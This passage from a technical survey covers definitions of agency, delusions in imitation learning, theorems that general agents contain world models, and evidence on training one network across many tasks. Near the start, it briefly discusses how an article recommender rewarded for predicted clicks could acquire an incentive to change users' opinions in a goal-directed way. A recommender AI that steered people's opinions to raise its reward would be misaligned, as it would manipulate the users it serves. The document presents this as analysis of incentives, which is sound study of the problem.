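Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that works out from such experiments which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it is correct under five assumptions, including that agents make the best available choice after every change. Real animals and AI systems don't always do this, so in practice the test could miss an agent that adapts poorly. The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes, which is the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe.

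The test can also find goals that nobody intended. Suppose developers reward an article recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this system has an incentive to change people's opinions depends on where the user model comes from, although researchers had previously argued that it would have none. If the developers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how articles affect opinions would change the data, the predicted clicks, and eventually the articles that the system recommends. The system's behaviour would then depend on how it could influence people, so the test would classify it as influencing their opinions in a goal-directed way.

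### Frozen policies and the processes that made them

If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally isn't, because its weights are frozen and it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. If someone rewired the controls in Breakout so that "left" moved the paddle right, a frozen policy that learned with the old controls would presumably keep missing the ball. Restarting training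 with the new controls would produce a policy that presses the opposite buttons.

Classifying the training of the program that beat Lee Sedol as an agent, but not the program itself, is useful for understanding specialists, even if it may seem strange. A frozen policy can look as if it is pursuing a goal because training fitted it to that goal in a particular environment. We shouldn't expect it to keep pursuing the goal when the environment changes in a way that training never covered.

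The definition gives an even odder result for Gato. If someone changes what Breakout's controls do and repeats Gato's behaviour cloning on the same recordings, they will get much the same model, because the recordings still show players using the old controls. Gato would change only if specialists first learned the altered game and produced new recordings. So for Gato's Atari games, the system that adapts has to include the specialists' training as well as Gato's own.

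A model can adapt within its context, changing its behaviour in response to what it has read or observed so far, without any change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues don't prove that such a model can pass the causal test of agency, but this can be inferred from the definition. Suppose a language agent is filling in a web form on which the "save" and "delete" buttons have swapped functions. It presses "save", sees that its work has disappeared, and presses "delete" from then on. In one sense its policy hasn't changed, since the same weights still map histories to actions. But the same might be true of a mouse, if a fixed set of biological rules determines how it learns from experience. The causal test depends on whether the mouse changes its choices after finding out that they have different effects, and the language agent has done that.

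Kenton and colleagues also note that humans pass the test easily because an experimenter can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. An experimenter can tell a chat model too, so it seems that a model with frozen weights could pass if it adapts reliably and for the right reason. The experimenter could check the reason much as with the mouse, by telling the model that neither button has any effect and seeing whether it stops favoring one. A model that passed with one pair of buttons might fail with another, so the test would need many variations.

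### Is a goal or a mechanism the better explanation?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's intentional stance and turn it into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly, by saying which outputs it gives for which inputs. They describe an "agent" by saying what it is trying to achieve. An observer gives the two kinds of description equal probability at first, watches how the system behaves, and then applies Bayes' rule:

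P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability that the goal-based descriptions together assigned to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device descriptions together assigned to it.

They apply this to a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal, and the calculation allows for occasional mistakes. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ possible devices, more than 100 trillion.

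Suppose the triangle climbs a staircase-shaped corridor to the red balloon in ten moves, and only one move at each step brings it closer. By the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the red-balloon description gives this walk a probability of 1/11, after averaging over all possible rates of error. Since each goal starts with a quarter of the weight, G is at least 1/44, or about 0.023. The device description has to learn a response to every situation separately. The first response in a new situation has probability 1/4, a second identical response has probability 2/5, and a third has probability 1/2. The staircase involves four situations, and the triangle meets two of them three times and the other two twice. This gives

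D = (1/4 × 2/5 × 1/2)² × (1/4 × 2/5)² = 0.000025

So the probability that the triangle is an agent is above 0.99, even though a device that goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns would have made exactly the same moves. That device gets a low probability because it is only one of a vast number that the observer considered. An observer who already suspected that the triangle was following this rule could reasonably conclude that it is a device, which is one reason to call the definition relative, as the paper's subtitle does.

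A falling stone is much better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device and agent descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, can play Go well even without the search, and "it wants to win at Go" describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights. Under the framework, a system can also change its goal in the middle of a walk and still count as an agent, as long as it does so rarely. That seems a reasonable standard for language agents too, given how often people cite their inconsistency as evidence against their agency.

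Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this approach. First, it reveals little about very simple choices. The mouse on the ice only ever chooses left or right, and no description of its goal could be much shorter than the word "right". Second, it is based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock does exactly what something trying to block the pipe would do.

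The first objection is much weaker if the observer watches the mouse in many different situations. Recording the rock's behaviour before and after somebody changes the pipe could also partly answer the second, because the goal of blocking the pipe would then predict that behaviour badly. But the observer would have to know to make that change, and the causal definition specifies which changes to make.

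The two tests still disagree about AlphaGo's policy network. Orseau and colleagues would count it as an agent because its goal explains its moves so well, but Kenton and colleagues generally don't count frozen policies like this one as agents. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would presumably keep trying to get more. This matters to someone who wants to know whether the network will still pursue victory under new conditions, but not to someone who only wants to predict its next move in an ordinary game.

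### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An expert's actions often reveal what the expert knows. A network that learns by imitation is trained to predict those actions. When it starts to act by itself, it may treat its own actions as equally informative, and so confuse what they cause with what they reveal. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses these mistakes, which it calls delusions.

For example, a mouse is in the middle of a long corridor with cheese at one end. It can smell the cheese and steps towards it nine times out of ten. A camera records the mouse's steps but not the smell. Someone trains a network to predict the steps and then uses it to control a robot mouse that can't smell.

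At first the network is equally likely to step left or right. Suppose it steps left. In the recordings, when a mouse's first step was to the left, the probability that the cheese was on the left was

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The network therefore does what a mouse that smelled cheese on the left would probably do, and steps left again with probability 0.82. After two steps left, it behaves as if the probability that the cheese is on the left were 0.99. But the correct probability is still 0.5, because the robot's first step was in effect a coin toss, which gives no information about where the cheese is, and the second step depended only on the first.

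The problem arises from a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the actions and the observations. Here, the confounder is the location of the cheese, which affected both the real mouse's steps and what it found at the end of the corridor. *Shaking the foundations* proposes treating each action the system has generated as a causal intervention, so that the system can learn about its task only from the action's *effects*. In the notation of causal inference, the robot should use P(cheese left | do(step left)), which is 0.5, instead of P(cheese left | step left), which is 0.9.

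This requires a model of what causes what, which ordinary recordings may not provide. The paper shows that training can supply one by using different teaching signals for observations and actions. The signal for observations is factual, so the network learns to predict what actually happened. For actions it is counterfactual, meaning roughly that a teacher indicates what the right action would have been in the learner's situation. A network that has gone to the wrong end of the corridor can then learn to turn round, a behaviour that would rarely appear in recordings of a mouse that nearly always went the right way.

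Imitation doesn't lead to delusions if there are no hidden confounders, because the system can then safely condition on its own past actions. The paper notes that many practical domains may not be much affected. Gato's Atari games are probably among them, because the specialists who produced the recordings saw much the same screens as Gato.

Text is probably a worse case. People usually know things that they don't write down, and someone who states a date confidently has often looked it up. A language model that guesses the date may continue as if it had looked it up too. RL could reduce this problem, because the model learns from what happened after its own guesses. This is another reason to distinguish a language model trained only on text from one that has also learned from the results of its own actions.

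### Why general competence requires a world model

Neither test of agency requires a system to be general, and both apply to a mouse that cares only about cheese. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead assume that a system can already achieve many different goals and ask what it must have learned to do so.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the next state will be s′ if the system takes action a in state s. Some researchers have hoped to do without such models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can respond directly to what it senses without building an internal picture of the world. Richens and colleagues cite Gato as one of the systems that seem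 to support him, since it does many tasks and nobody built a world model into it.

Their Theorem 1 makes the following assumptions.

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The policy sees the complete state, and always chooses the same action if the history and the goal are the same.
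- The policy takes a goal as one of its inputs. For every goal up to a certain depth n, it succeeds with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy.

The number δ is the failure rate. If the best policy would achieve some goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the system must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the system must complete in order. Cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger has a depth of 3. A goal may also allow alternatives, such as cleaning the rooms in either order.

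In the proof, we give the policy a series of choices and observe which option it takes. Suppose we want to find the probability p that pressing a certain switch turns on a light. We give the policy a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can start with action A, and then the light must come on *at most* k times in the next N presses. Or it can start with action B, and then the light must come on *more than* k times. The first action commits the policy to one of these outcomes, so if the policy is competent, that action shows which outcome is more likely.

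We then repeat the question with increasing values of k. When k is small, the policy should choose B, because the light will probably come on more than k times. When k is large, it should choose A. A perfect policy switches from B to A at the median number of successes, which is close to pN. If there are 50 presses and the policy switches at k = 25, p must be about one half. An imperfect policy may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its failure rate also limits how far off it can be. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, we can recover all the transition probabilities without looking inside the system.

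The error in each recovered probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.75 at a goal depth of 2 and about 0.075 at a depth of 101. The first figure is uninformative, because if the true probability is 0.5, no estimate between 0 and 1 can be wrong by more than 0.5. The construction in the proof also doesn't work at depth 2, because a single press requires a depth of 3. At depth 101, which corresponds to 50 presses, the bound is informative. Making it ten times smaller again would require goals about a hundred times as deep.

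For any fixed δ below 1, the bound on the error shrinks to zero as n grows, so even a very unreliable system must have accurate probability estimates if it can handle sufficiently deep goals. But a system can be quite competent and still have poor estimates for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, so the system might assign the outcome a probability of zero.

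Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained their systems on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then gave them goals of increasing depth. As the maximum depth setting rose from 10 to 600, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 for the systems with the least experience, but from 0.066 to 0.031 for those with the most. Deeper goals help much more when the system has learned more about its environment. The recovery worked even though every system failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about the failure rate.

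However, the systems in this experiment already planned with an explicit world model. The procedure didn't have access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from behaviour, but it isn't independent evidence that a system without an explicit model, such as Gato, has learned an implicit one. For that we have to rely on the theorem and on its assumptions being at least roughly true of the system.

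Here, "contain" means that somebody could extract the information from the policy by asking enough questions. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that the system uses this information to plan. Finding planning inside a trained network takes different experiments, which examine the network's internal activity. The theorem does show that a system can't become generally competent without learning how the world works. Where the world is too complicated or unpredictable to learn, no training method can produce a policy that meets the theorem's standard of competence.

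### Short-sighted goals, random choices and hidden states

The result depends on goals that take several steps. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues consider myopic systems, which optimize only for what happens immediately after their next action. They prove that even a perfect myopic policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in that world the probability of a particular outcome could be anything from 0 to 1.

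Theorem 1 does not cover random choices or incomplete observations, both of which are common in real systems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to both.

Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, and the proof now requires a failure rate below one half. A policy could choose between "at most k" and "more than k" successes by tossing a coin. Because the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1, this policy would succeed half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best policy. A failure rate of one half would therefore allow a policy that contains no information about the switch and the light.

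The extension to incomplete observations is more surprising, because it implies that a system contains an accurate model of its surroundings even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof don't require the system to identify its current state. They have no deadline, so a policy that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as many times as necessary. The system's only real decision is the first one, between A and B, and making it correctly requires information about which outcome is more likely.

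This result holds only because the goals refer to the true states of the world. If they referred to what the system observes, a system for which everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result. The theorem establishes what a system that sees nothing would have to know to be so competent, but not how it could have become so. The extension is therefore less reassuring than its title suggests for language agents, which usually see only a small part of the system they are operating and often have to finish within a budget.

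Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original proof uses goals that can involve an enormous number of alternative sequences, because a light can come on 25 times out of 50 in many different orders. The new proof needs only two alternatives at a time, such as "the light comes on three times in a row" and "the light stays off once". Suppose p, the probability that the light comes on, is 0.7. The light comes on three times in a row with probability 0.343 and stays off once with probability 0.3, so a perfect policy chooses the first alternative. If the first alternative requires four times in a row instead, its probability falls to 0.240 and the policy chooses the second. These two choices alone show that p is between 0.68 and 0.72. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, since competence at a limited range of simple goals is a more believable assumption than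 competence at every possible goal.

### Which systems the theorem covers

Theorem 1 assumes a policy that accepts goals and is good at achieving them, and derives a world model from that competence, so it doesn't define agency. Having a world model doesn't imply that a system pursues goals, either. A program that forecasts the weather may have an excellent model of the atmosphere without trying to bring about any particular weather.

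The theorem also doesn't apply to a policy that can't be given different goals. AlphaGo has only one goal, so we can't ask it to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" of anything. It may well contain a model of Go, and its search looks ahead through possible continuations, but neither follows from the theorem. The same is true of a Breakout specialist, however well it plays.

Gato is harder to classify. For the theorem to apply, Gato would have to be competent at a range of goals within one environment, but its 604 tasks are spread across many environments. If Gato can play Breakout only as its experts did, for example, a user can't direct it to break exactly 12 bricks and then let the ball go. "General" therefore means something different here than in "generalist agent", and the 604 tasks don't by themselves show that Gato has an accurate model of any of its environments.

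Language agents fit the form of the theorem better because people can give them new goals in words. Whether they are competent enough at long sequences of sub-goals is an empirical question whose answer will vary by environment. A language agent might have an accurate implicit model of a file system but a poor one of an unfamiliar game.

A system that moves between environments also needs to know what causes what. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with a 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that a system able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model of it. Suppose a room has a lamp and a light sensor. A system can achieve any goal involving the two if it knows how each action changes the pair, even if it doesn't know whether the lamp affects the sensor or the sensor affects the lamp. But if someone covers the sensor,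 the system can't tell whether the lamp will go out unless it knows which affects the other.

So adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. This connects generality with the causal definition of an agent, which also depends on what a system would do if its actions had different effects. A system that could pass that test across a wide enough range of changes would need to know a good deal about causes and effects. A mouse that only has to notice where the cheese has gone would still be an agent, though it would need to know much less.

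## Training by reward on one task or on many

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes a system that is already competent at many goals. Reinforcement learning has mostly produced systems that are each competent at one task. When researchers trained one network by reward on many tasks, it often did worse than separate networks because of how the training updates work.

### Learning a game from its score

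DeepMind's DQN (short for "deep Q-network") learned Atari games from the screen image and the score. Q(s, a) is the return that a player can expect after taking action a in state s, if it plays as well as possible from then on. Anyone who knew Q exactly could play perfectly by always picking the action with the highest value. Q-learning starts with guesses and corrects each one using the next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

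The reward is r, the next state is s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current guess for "left" in Breakout is 4. The player moves left, breaks a brick worth 1 point, and reaches a state where the best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the guess was 1.5 too low. With α = 0.1, the guess rises by a tenth of that, to 4.15. Over many plays, these corrections raise the estimates for earlier moves that made later points possible.

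Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table of values, so DQN uses a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a value for each joystick action. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target. DQN stores its past experience and trains on random samples of it, because successive frames are too similar to learn from in order. It also computes the targets with an older copy of the network so the targets don't shift with every update.

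DeepMind's 2015 paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, tested DQN on 49 games and found that it got more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. Plaat credits DQN with human-level play in six games in 2013 and in 49 in 2015, but the second figure is too high. DeepMind used the same architecture and training procedure for every game, but, as Plaat notes, a network trained on one game couldn't play another well.

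### Learning Go from self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from random play and learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) knowing only the rules. Its network takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is p, a probability for each legal move, and the other is v, a prediction of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Training repeats a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program explores several hundred continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has rarely tried.
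2. It converts the number of times it explored each move into probabilities π, chooses a move using them, and continues against itself until the game ends with result z.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v towards z.

Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%. The search finds that A loses a group of stones a few moves later, and uses 600 of its 800 explorations on B. The training target for B is then 75%, so the network will give B a higher probability in similar positions, even before any search. A better network also improves the next search, which is why the cycle can keep improving without human games to copy.

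AlphaZero beat the leading chess and shogi programs and an earlier version of AlphaGo. It did so with a separate network for each game.

### General algorithms, separate networks

AlphaZero needs the rules of a game to search ahead, but MuZero, its 2019 successor, learns a model to use in their place. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts that methods of this kind learn. The first turns what the player has seen into an internal state, the second predicts the next internal state and the reward for a given action, and the third supplies the policy and value that guide the search. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set new records on Atari, again with separate training for each game.

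DQN failed at some Atari games because the player has to take many unrewarded actions before scoring. Agent57 (2020) learns a range of policies, from very exploratory ones to ones that simply collect points, and a controller chooses among them during training. It was the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains its policy on play simulated by the model. With this method, it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without recordings of human play. Both Agent57 and DreamerV3 train from scratch for each task.

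Programs that beat the human benchmark on Atari can still fall short of the best human players. Researchers usually report a human-normalised score, which works like the expert score but uses a human player instead of a specialist. That player has typically had about two hours of play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some programs average more than 10,000% on this measure, largely because of enormous scores in a few games. With the human world record as the benchmark instead, no program averages even 80%.

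Researchers still normally train a separate agent for each task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports five training runs on each of ten games and includes DreamerV3 among its comparisons. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) uses the same settings for 103 simulated robot tasks but fits every part of its system separately for each one. Separate training makes sense for comparing algorithms, since with a shared network it would be harder to tell whether a poor result came from a weak algorithm or a bad combination of tasks.

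### Two games on different scales

Suppose one network has to learn two games. A good play returns 2 points in game A and 2,000 in game B, and a bad play returns 0 in both. The network outputs a policy and also an estimate v of the expected return, which is 1 in A and 1,000 in B. A common training rule changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(G − v) × gradient of log π(a | s)

where G is the return the player actually got. If the play went better than expected, the rule makes its actions more likely. After a good play, G − v is 1 in game A and 1,000 in game B. So if both games depend on a weight to a similar degree, game B moves it about a thousand times as far. One can lower the learning rate until B stops disrupting the network, but then A hardly learns at all.

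A step in Pong earns −1, 0 or 1, while a step in Ms. Pac-Man can earn hundreds or thousands of points (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018, *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*). DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, but this changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600. After clipping, both are worth 1, so the trained player eats pellets and ignores the ghosts. Clipping also doesn't make returns equal across games, because a game that gives a reward every second still produces larger returns than one that gives a reward every minute.

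PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and Hessel describe, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the updates. For each game it keeps a running estimate of the mean return μ and the standard deviation σ. The network predicts a normalised value n, which converts back into points as v = σn + μ. The training rule then uses

(G − μ) / σ − n

in place of G − v. In the example, μ and σ are both 1 in game A and both 1,000 in game B, and n is 0 in both. After a good play the new quantity is (2 − 1) / 1 = 1 in A and (2,000 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 1 in B. The games now have equal influence, and a ghost is still worth more than a pellet.

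The statistics have to keep changing as the player improves, and each change would alter the number of points that a given network output represents. Suppose the network gives a state of game B a normalised value of 0.5, which means 1,000 × 0.5 + 1,000 = 1,500 points. As the player gets better, μ rises to 1,500 and σ falls to 500. The same 0.5 would now mean 1,750 points, although the network has learned nothing new about that state. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer whenever the statistics change, so that the output becomes 0 and still means 1,500 points.

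*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) tested PopArt on one network learning 57 Atari games at once. It added the method to IMPALA, a DeepMind training system that collects experience from many games in parallel. With clipped rewards, PopArt raised the median human-normalised score from 59.7% to 110.7%. Without clipping, IMPALA alone scored 0.3%, which means it learned essentially nothing in at least half the games, while IMPALA with PopArt scored 107.0%. The policy received no game label and had to identify each game from the screen.

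PopArt gives each game its own value output during training, so the gain could have come from the extra weights. Hessel and colleagues checked this by training a version with separate value outputs but no rescaling, and it did slightly worse than plain IMPALA.

The PopArt network did better than 57 separate DQN networks trained on the same total number of frames, but DQN was already an old method by then. The original 2018 IMPALA paper reported a median of about 192% for the same kind of network trained separately on each game. By this rough comparison, PopArt closed a little over a third of the gap between the shared network and the specialists.

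### Games that pull in different directions

PopArt changes the size of each game's effect on the shared weights but can't change its direction. Pu and colleagues say that two tasks conflict when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative. In that case, a small step that improves one task makes the other worse.

In a network with only two weights, game A might improve fastest if the weights change in the direction (3, 1), and game B in the direction (−2, 2). The dot product of these directions is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4, which is negative, so the games conflict. Adding the directions gives (1, 3), which still improves both games, though more slowly than each could improve alone. If game A's rewards were ten times larger, the sum would be (30, 10) + (−2, 2) = (28, 12). Its dot product with game B's direction is −32, so game B would get worse. Conflict does much more damage when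 the reward scales are unequal, which helps explain why rescaling alone was so effective.

*T3S* (2026) uses the term "destructive interference" for cases where shared training does worse than separate training. It notes that differences in difficulty can lead to too much training on the easy tasks, and addresses this with a scheduler that gives more training to tasks on which the network has made little progress or is learning slowly.

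A network can even lose a skill it had begun to learn. Pu and colleagues trained one MuZero-style model, UniZero, on eight Atari games. It learned Pong quickly and kept playing it well. In Seaquest, a submarine game that requires more exploration, its scores improved at first and then collapsed. At that point, a growing share of the network's units had stopped responding to their inputs, and its internal values had become very large. Both are signs that a network has lost plasticity, its ability to keep learning from new data. This loss may have caused the collapse, since changes that kept the units active also improved the scores, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

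Limited capacity contributes too. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found that gradient conflicts became less frequent as they enlarged the network that estimates values. But enlarging an ordinary network made performance worse, and the extra size helped only in a design that keeps the network's internal signals within a stable range.

### Learning many games from recordings

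Nauman and colleagues observe that, because of these difficulties, people who build generalists usually train them to copy specialists rather than by trial and error on many tasks at once. Reed and colleagues did this with Gato, using recordings of specialists. Two Atari studies from 2022 also used recordings, but made more use of the rewards in them.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, by Kuang-Huei Lee and colleagues at Google, trained a network on recordings of DQN networks as they learned, so the data includes both poor and good play. Each recorded step is labelled with the return that followed. The network learns to predict the action from recent screens and this label, and at test time it produces actions that tend to go with a high return. This resembles behaviour cloning with an extra input. Luo and colleagues point out that asking for a high return can select good behaviour from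 the recordings but can't produce anything the recorded players never tried.

Lee and colleagues trained on 41 games and kept five others for testing. A single network with up to 200 million weights played the training games at close to human level, and larger networks did better. For the five held-out games, they fine-tuned the network on a small amount of recorded play. Training on the 41 games gave the network a useful start on a new game but did not enable it to play that game without further training.

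Scaled Q-learning, from a 2022 paper by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, applies the Q-learning update to the same kind of data. This helps when the recorded play is poor. If one player opened well and lost while another opened badly and recovered, Q-learning can combine the good opening with the good recovery, because the maximum in its update takes the best known continuation. But the network may overestimate the value of actions that nobody tried in the recordings, and there is no further play to correct the mistake. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a penalty that lowers the values of such actions.

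Networks of up to 80 million weights reached near-human play on 40 games. In the most demanding test, the players in the training data averaged only 51% of human level, and the shared network still outperformed them. It also outperformed networks that use return labels, especially when the data was poor. A generalist therefore doesn't have to be worse than the specialists it learns from, provided that it learns from their rewards as well as their actions.

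### One network, many games, fresh experience

Few studies compare a shared network with specialists that use nearly the same method and learn from their own play. In one of the clearest, Pu and colleagues trained 26 UniZero networks, one for each of 26 Atari games, with only a small amount of play per game, and then trained single networks on all 26. They also built ScaleZero, which replaces some of UniZero's layers with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller sub-networks of which only a few process any given input. Updates from different games can then change different weights.

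| System | Atari mean | Atari median | Robot-control mean | Robot-control median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate UniZero networks | 0.38 | 0.21 | 787.2 | 875.1 |
| One UniZero network | 0.31 | 0.16 | Not reported | Not reported |
| One ScaleZero network | 0.39 | 0.16 | 769.7 | 887.3 |

The Atari scores are human-normalised, so 1 is human level. Sharing one ordinary network across games lowered both the mean and the median. ScaleZero's mixture of experts restored the mean, but the median stayed at 0.16, so gains in some games, including Seaquest, made up for losses in typical ones.

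Pu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 18 simulated robot tasks and emphasise ScaleZero's higher median score. But ScaleZero did worse than the specialists on 11 tasks, better on five, and equally well on two. In one task, spinning an object with a finger, it scored 574.2 compared with the specialist's 810.7. The median rose only because the tasks in the middle of the ranking happened to be among those that improved. It would be fairer to say that ScaleZero came close to the specialists than that it matched them.

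Other remedies that Pu and colleagues tried on the eight-game set helped less. Giving the network the current game's identity sped up learning on the easy games but didn't prevent the collapse. Directly correcting the conflicting gradients made each training step about 40% slower and worked on only some of the games.

### Robot control and the benefit of a shared body

In simulated robot control, a policy sets the forces at a robot's joints. TD-MPC2, a method from 2024, learns a world model and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it outperformed DreamerV3 across 104 tasks, using the same settings throughout but training separately on each task. Its developers also trained networks of 1 million to 317 million weights, each on 80 tasks, and found that every increase in size improved performance. *Mixture-of-World Models*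 (2026) notes that these shared networks learned from a fixed collection of 545 million recorded steps rather than gathering their own experience.

Newt, the successor to TD-MPC2, learns from its own experience. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, trained this one agent on 200 tasks that include walking, handling objects and playing simple arcade games. Because several tasks look identical at the start, Newt receives a sentence describing the kind of body it controls and what to do. Rewards differ in size between tasks, so Newt predicts returns on a logarithmic scale and treats the prediction as a choice among categories. This keeps a large error in one task from outweighing errors in the others.

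Newt also relies heavily on specialists. Hansen and colleagues first trained a separate TD-MPC2 agent for each of the 200 tasks and recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations from each. Newt trains on these demonstrations before it starts to act, and they make up half of its training data afterwards. Its success shows that one network can hold 200 skills, but it isn't evidence that trial and error on the 200 tasks would have discovered those skills without the demonstrations.

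Planning may not be the reason Newt works. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested MR.Q on the same 200 tasks. MR.Q learns to predict the next internal state and the reward, which improves how the network represents its surroundings, but it doesn't use these predictions to plan. It matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks and needed less computing time. However, the main comparison stopped after 10 million steps, a tenth of the usual number for these tasks, and longer runs went to 50 million. A simpler method without the learned predictions also matched or beat Newt in the four groups where it was tested. So some of MR.Q's lead may come from Newt's weakness when it has little experience.

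The most favourable evidence for sharing one network across tasks comes from Nauman and colleagues. Their method, BRC, combines a large, stable value network with the prediction by categories that Newt also uses. It also learns a short code for each task, which lets the network place similar tasks close together. On 20 tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, the shared network needed about half as much experience as the best specialists and one-fortieth as many weight updates. The size and design of the value network accounted for about 60% of BRC's improvement over a basic shared network.

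Sharing hurt on Atari but helped here, most likely because the humanoid tasks have a body in common. A network that has learned to keep the robot upright while it walks can use this when the robot runs or climbs stairs, whereas steering a submarine in one Atari game teaches little about returning a ball in another. Nauman and colleagues report that training on more tasks improved performance when the tasks shared a body. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) also trains one network on up to 14 humanoid tasks, and reports that it learned from less experience than competing methods with only 16 million weights. A very large network is therefore not always necessary when the tasks are closely related.

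### Rewarding adaptation itself

An Atari screen shows which game is on, so a large enough network could in principle learn 57 unrelated routines and select the right one. DeepMind designed XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, to make this impossible. Software generates its landscape, objects and goals, such as holding a purple ball or staying out of an opponent's sight. According to Luo and colleagues, the partners and opponents also vary. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind reported that each final agent had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The training process kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Without further training, the agents scored at least some reward on nearly all the held-out tasks that a person could do, including versions of hide-and-seek.

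AdA, short for "adaptive agent", went further in 2023 with tasks that have hidden rules, set in a new version of XLand. For example, touching a black cube with a yellow pyramid might turn them into the purple ball that the goal requires in one task, but destroy both objects in the next. The agent gets several attempts at each task. The world resets between attempts, but the agent's memory doesn't, so it can use what it learned in earlier attempts.

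No fixed routine can get a high return on tasks like these. A policy does well only if it tries things out, remembers what happened and uses the result, so training by reward favours policies that do this. DeepMind reported that AdA, whose weights don't change during a test, adapted to new tasks about as fast as people did. It attributed this to the huge variety of training tasks, a network with a large memory, and a curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

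Unlike most frozen policies, AdA could probably pass the causal test of Kenton and colleagues in the kind of world it trained on, since its training rewarded adapting to new effects. Breadth of training has a different value here than on Atari, because it makes memorising solutions useless and so produces an ability that no single task would require. But AdA always had the same body and controls in worlds with the same physics, so it would presumably fail at Breakout.

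### The price of sharing weights

How much performance is lost by sharing one model across tasks depends on the tasks and the training method, and careful design has greatly reduced the loss. Rescaling has the strongest evidence, because Hessel and colleagues changed little else and the effect was very large. Larger value networks and mixtures of experts also help, though experiments with them usually changed several things at once. Planning seems less important than Newt's design suggested.

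Many of these remedies reduce how much of the network the tasks share. PopArt keeps a separate value output for each game, and ScaleZero sends different inputs through different experts. In its robot experiments, ScaleZero also has a separate input network for every task. *PWM*, another robot-control method, shares only its world model and then extracts a policy for each task in under ten minutes. The extent to which tasks share one set of weights is therefore a matter of degree, and a network with enough separate parts could amount to a collection of specialists stored in one file.

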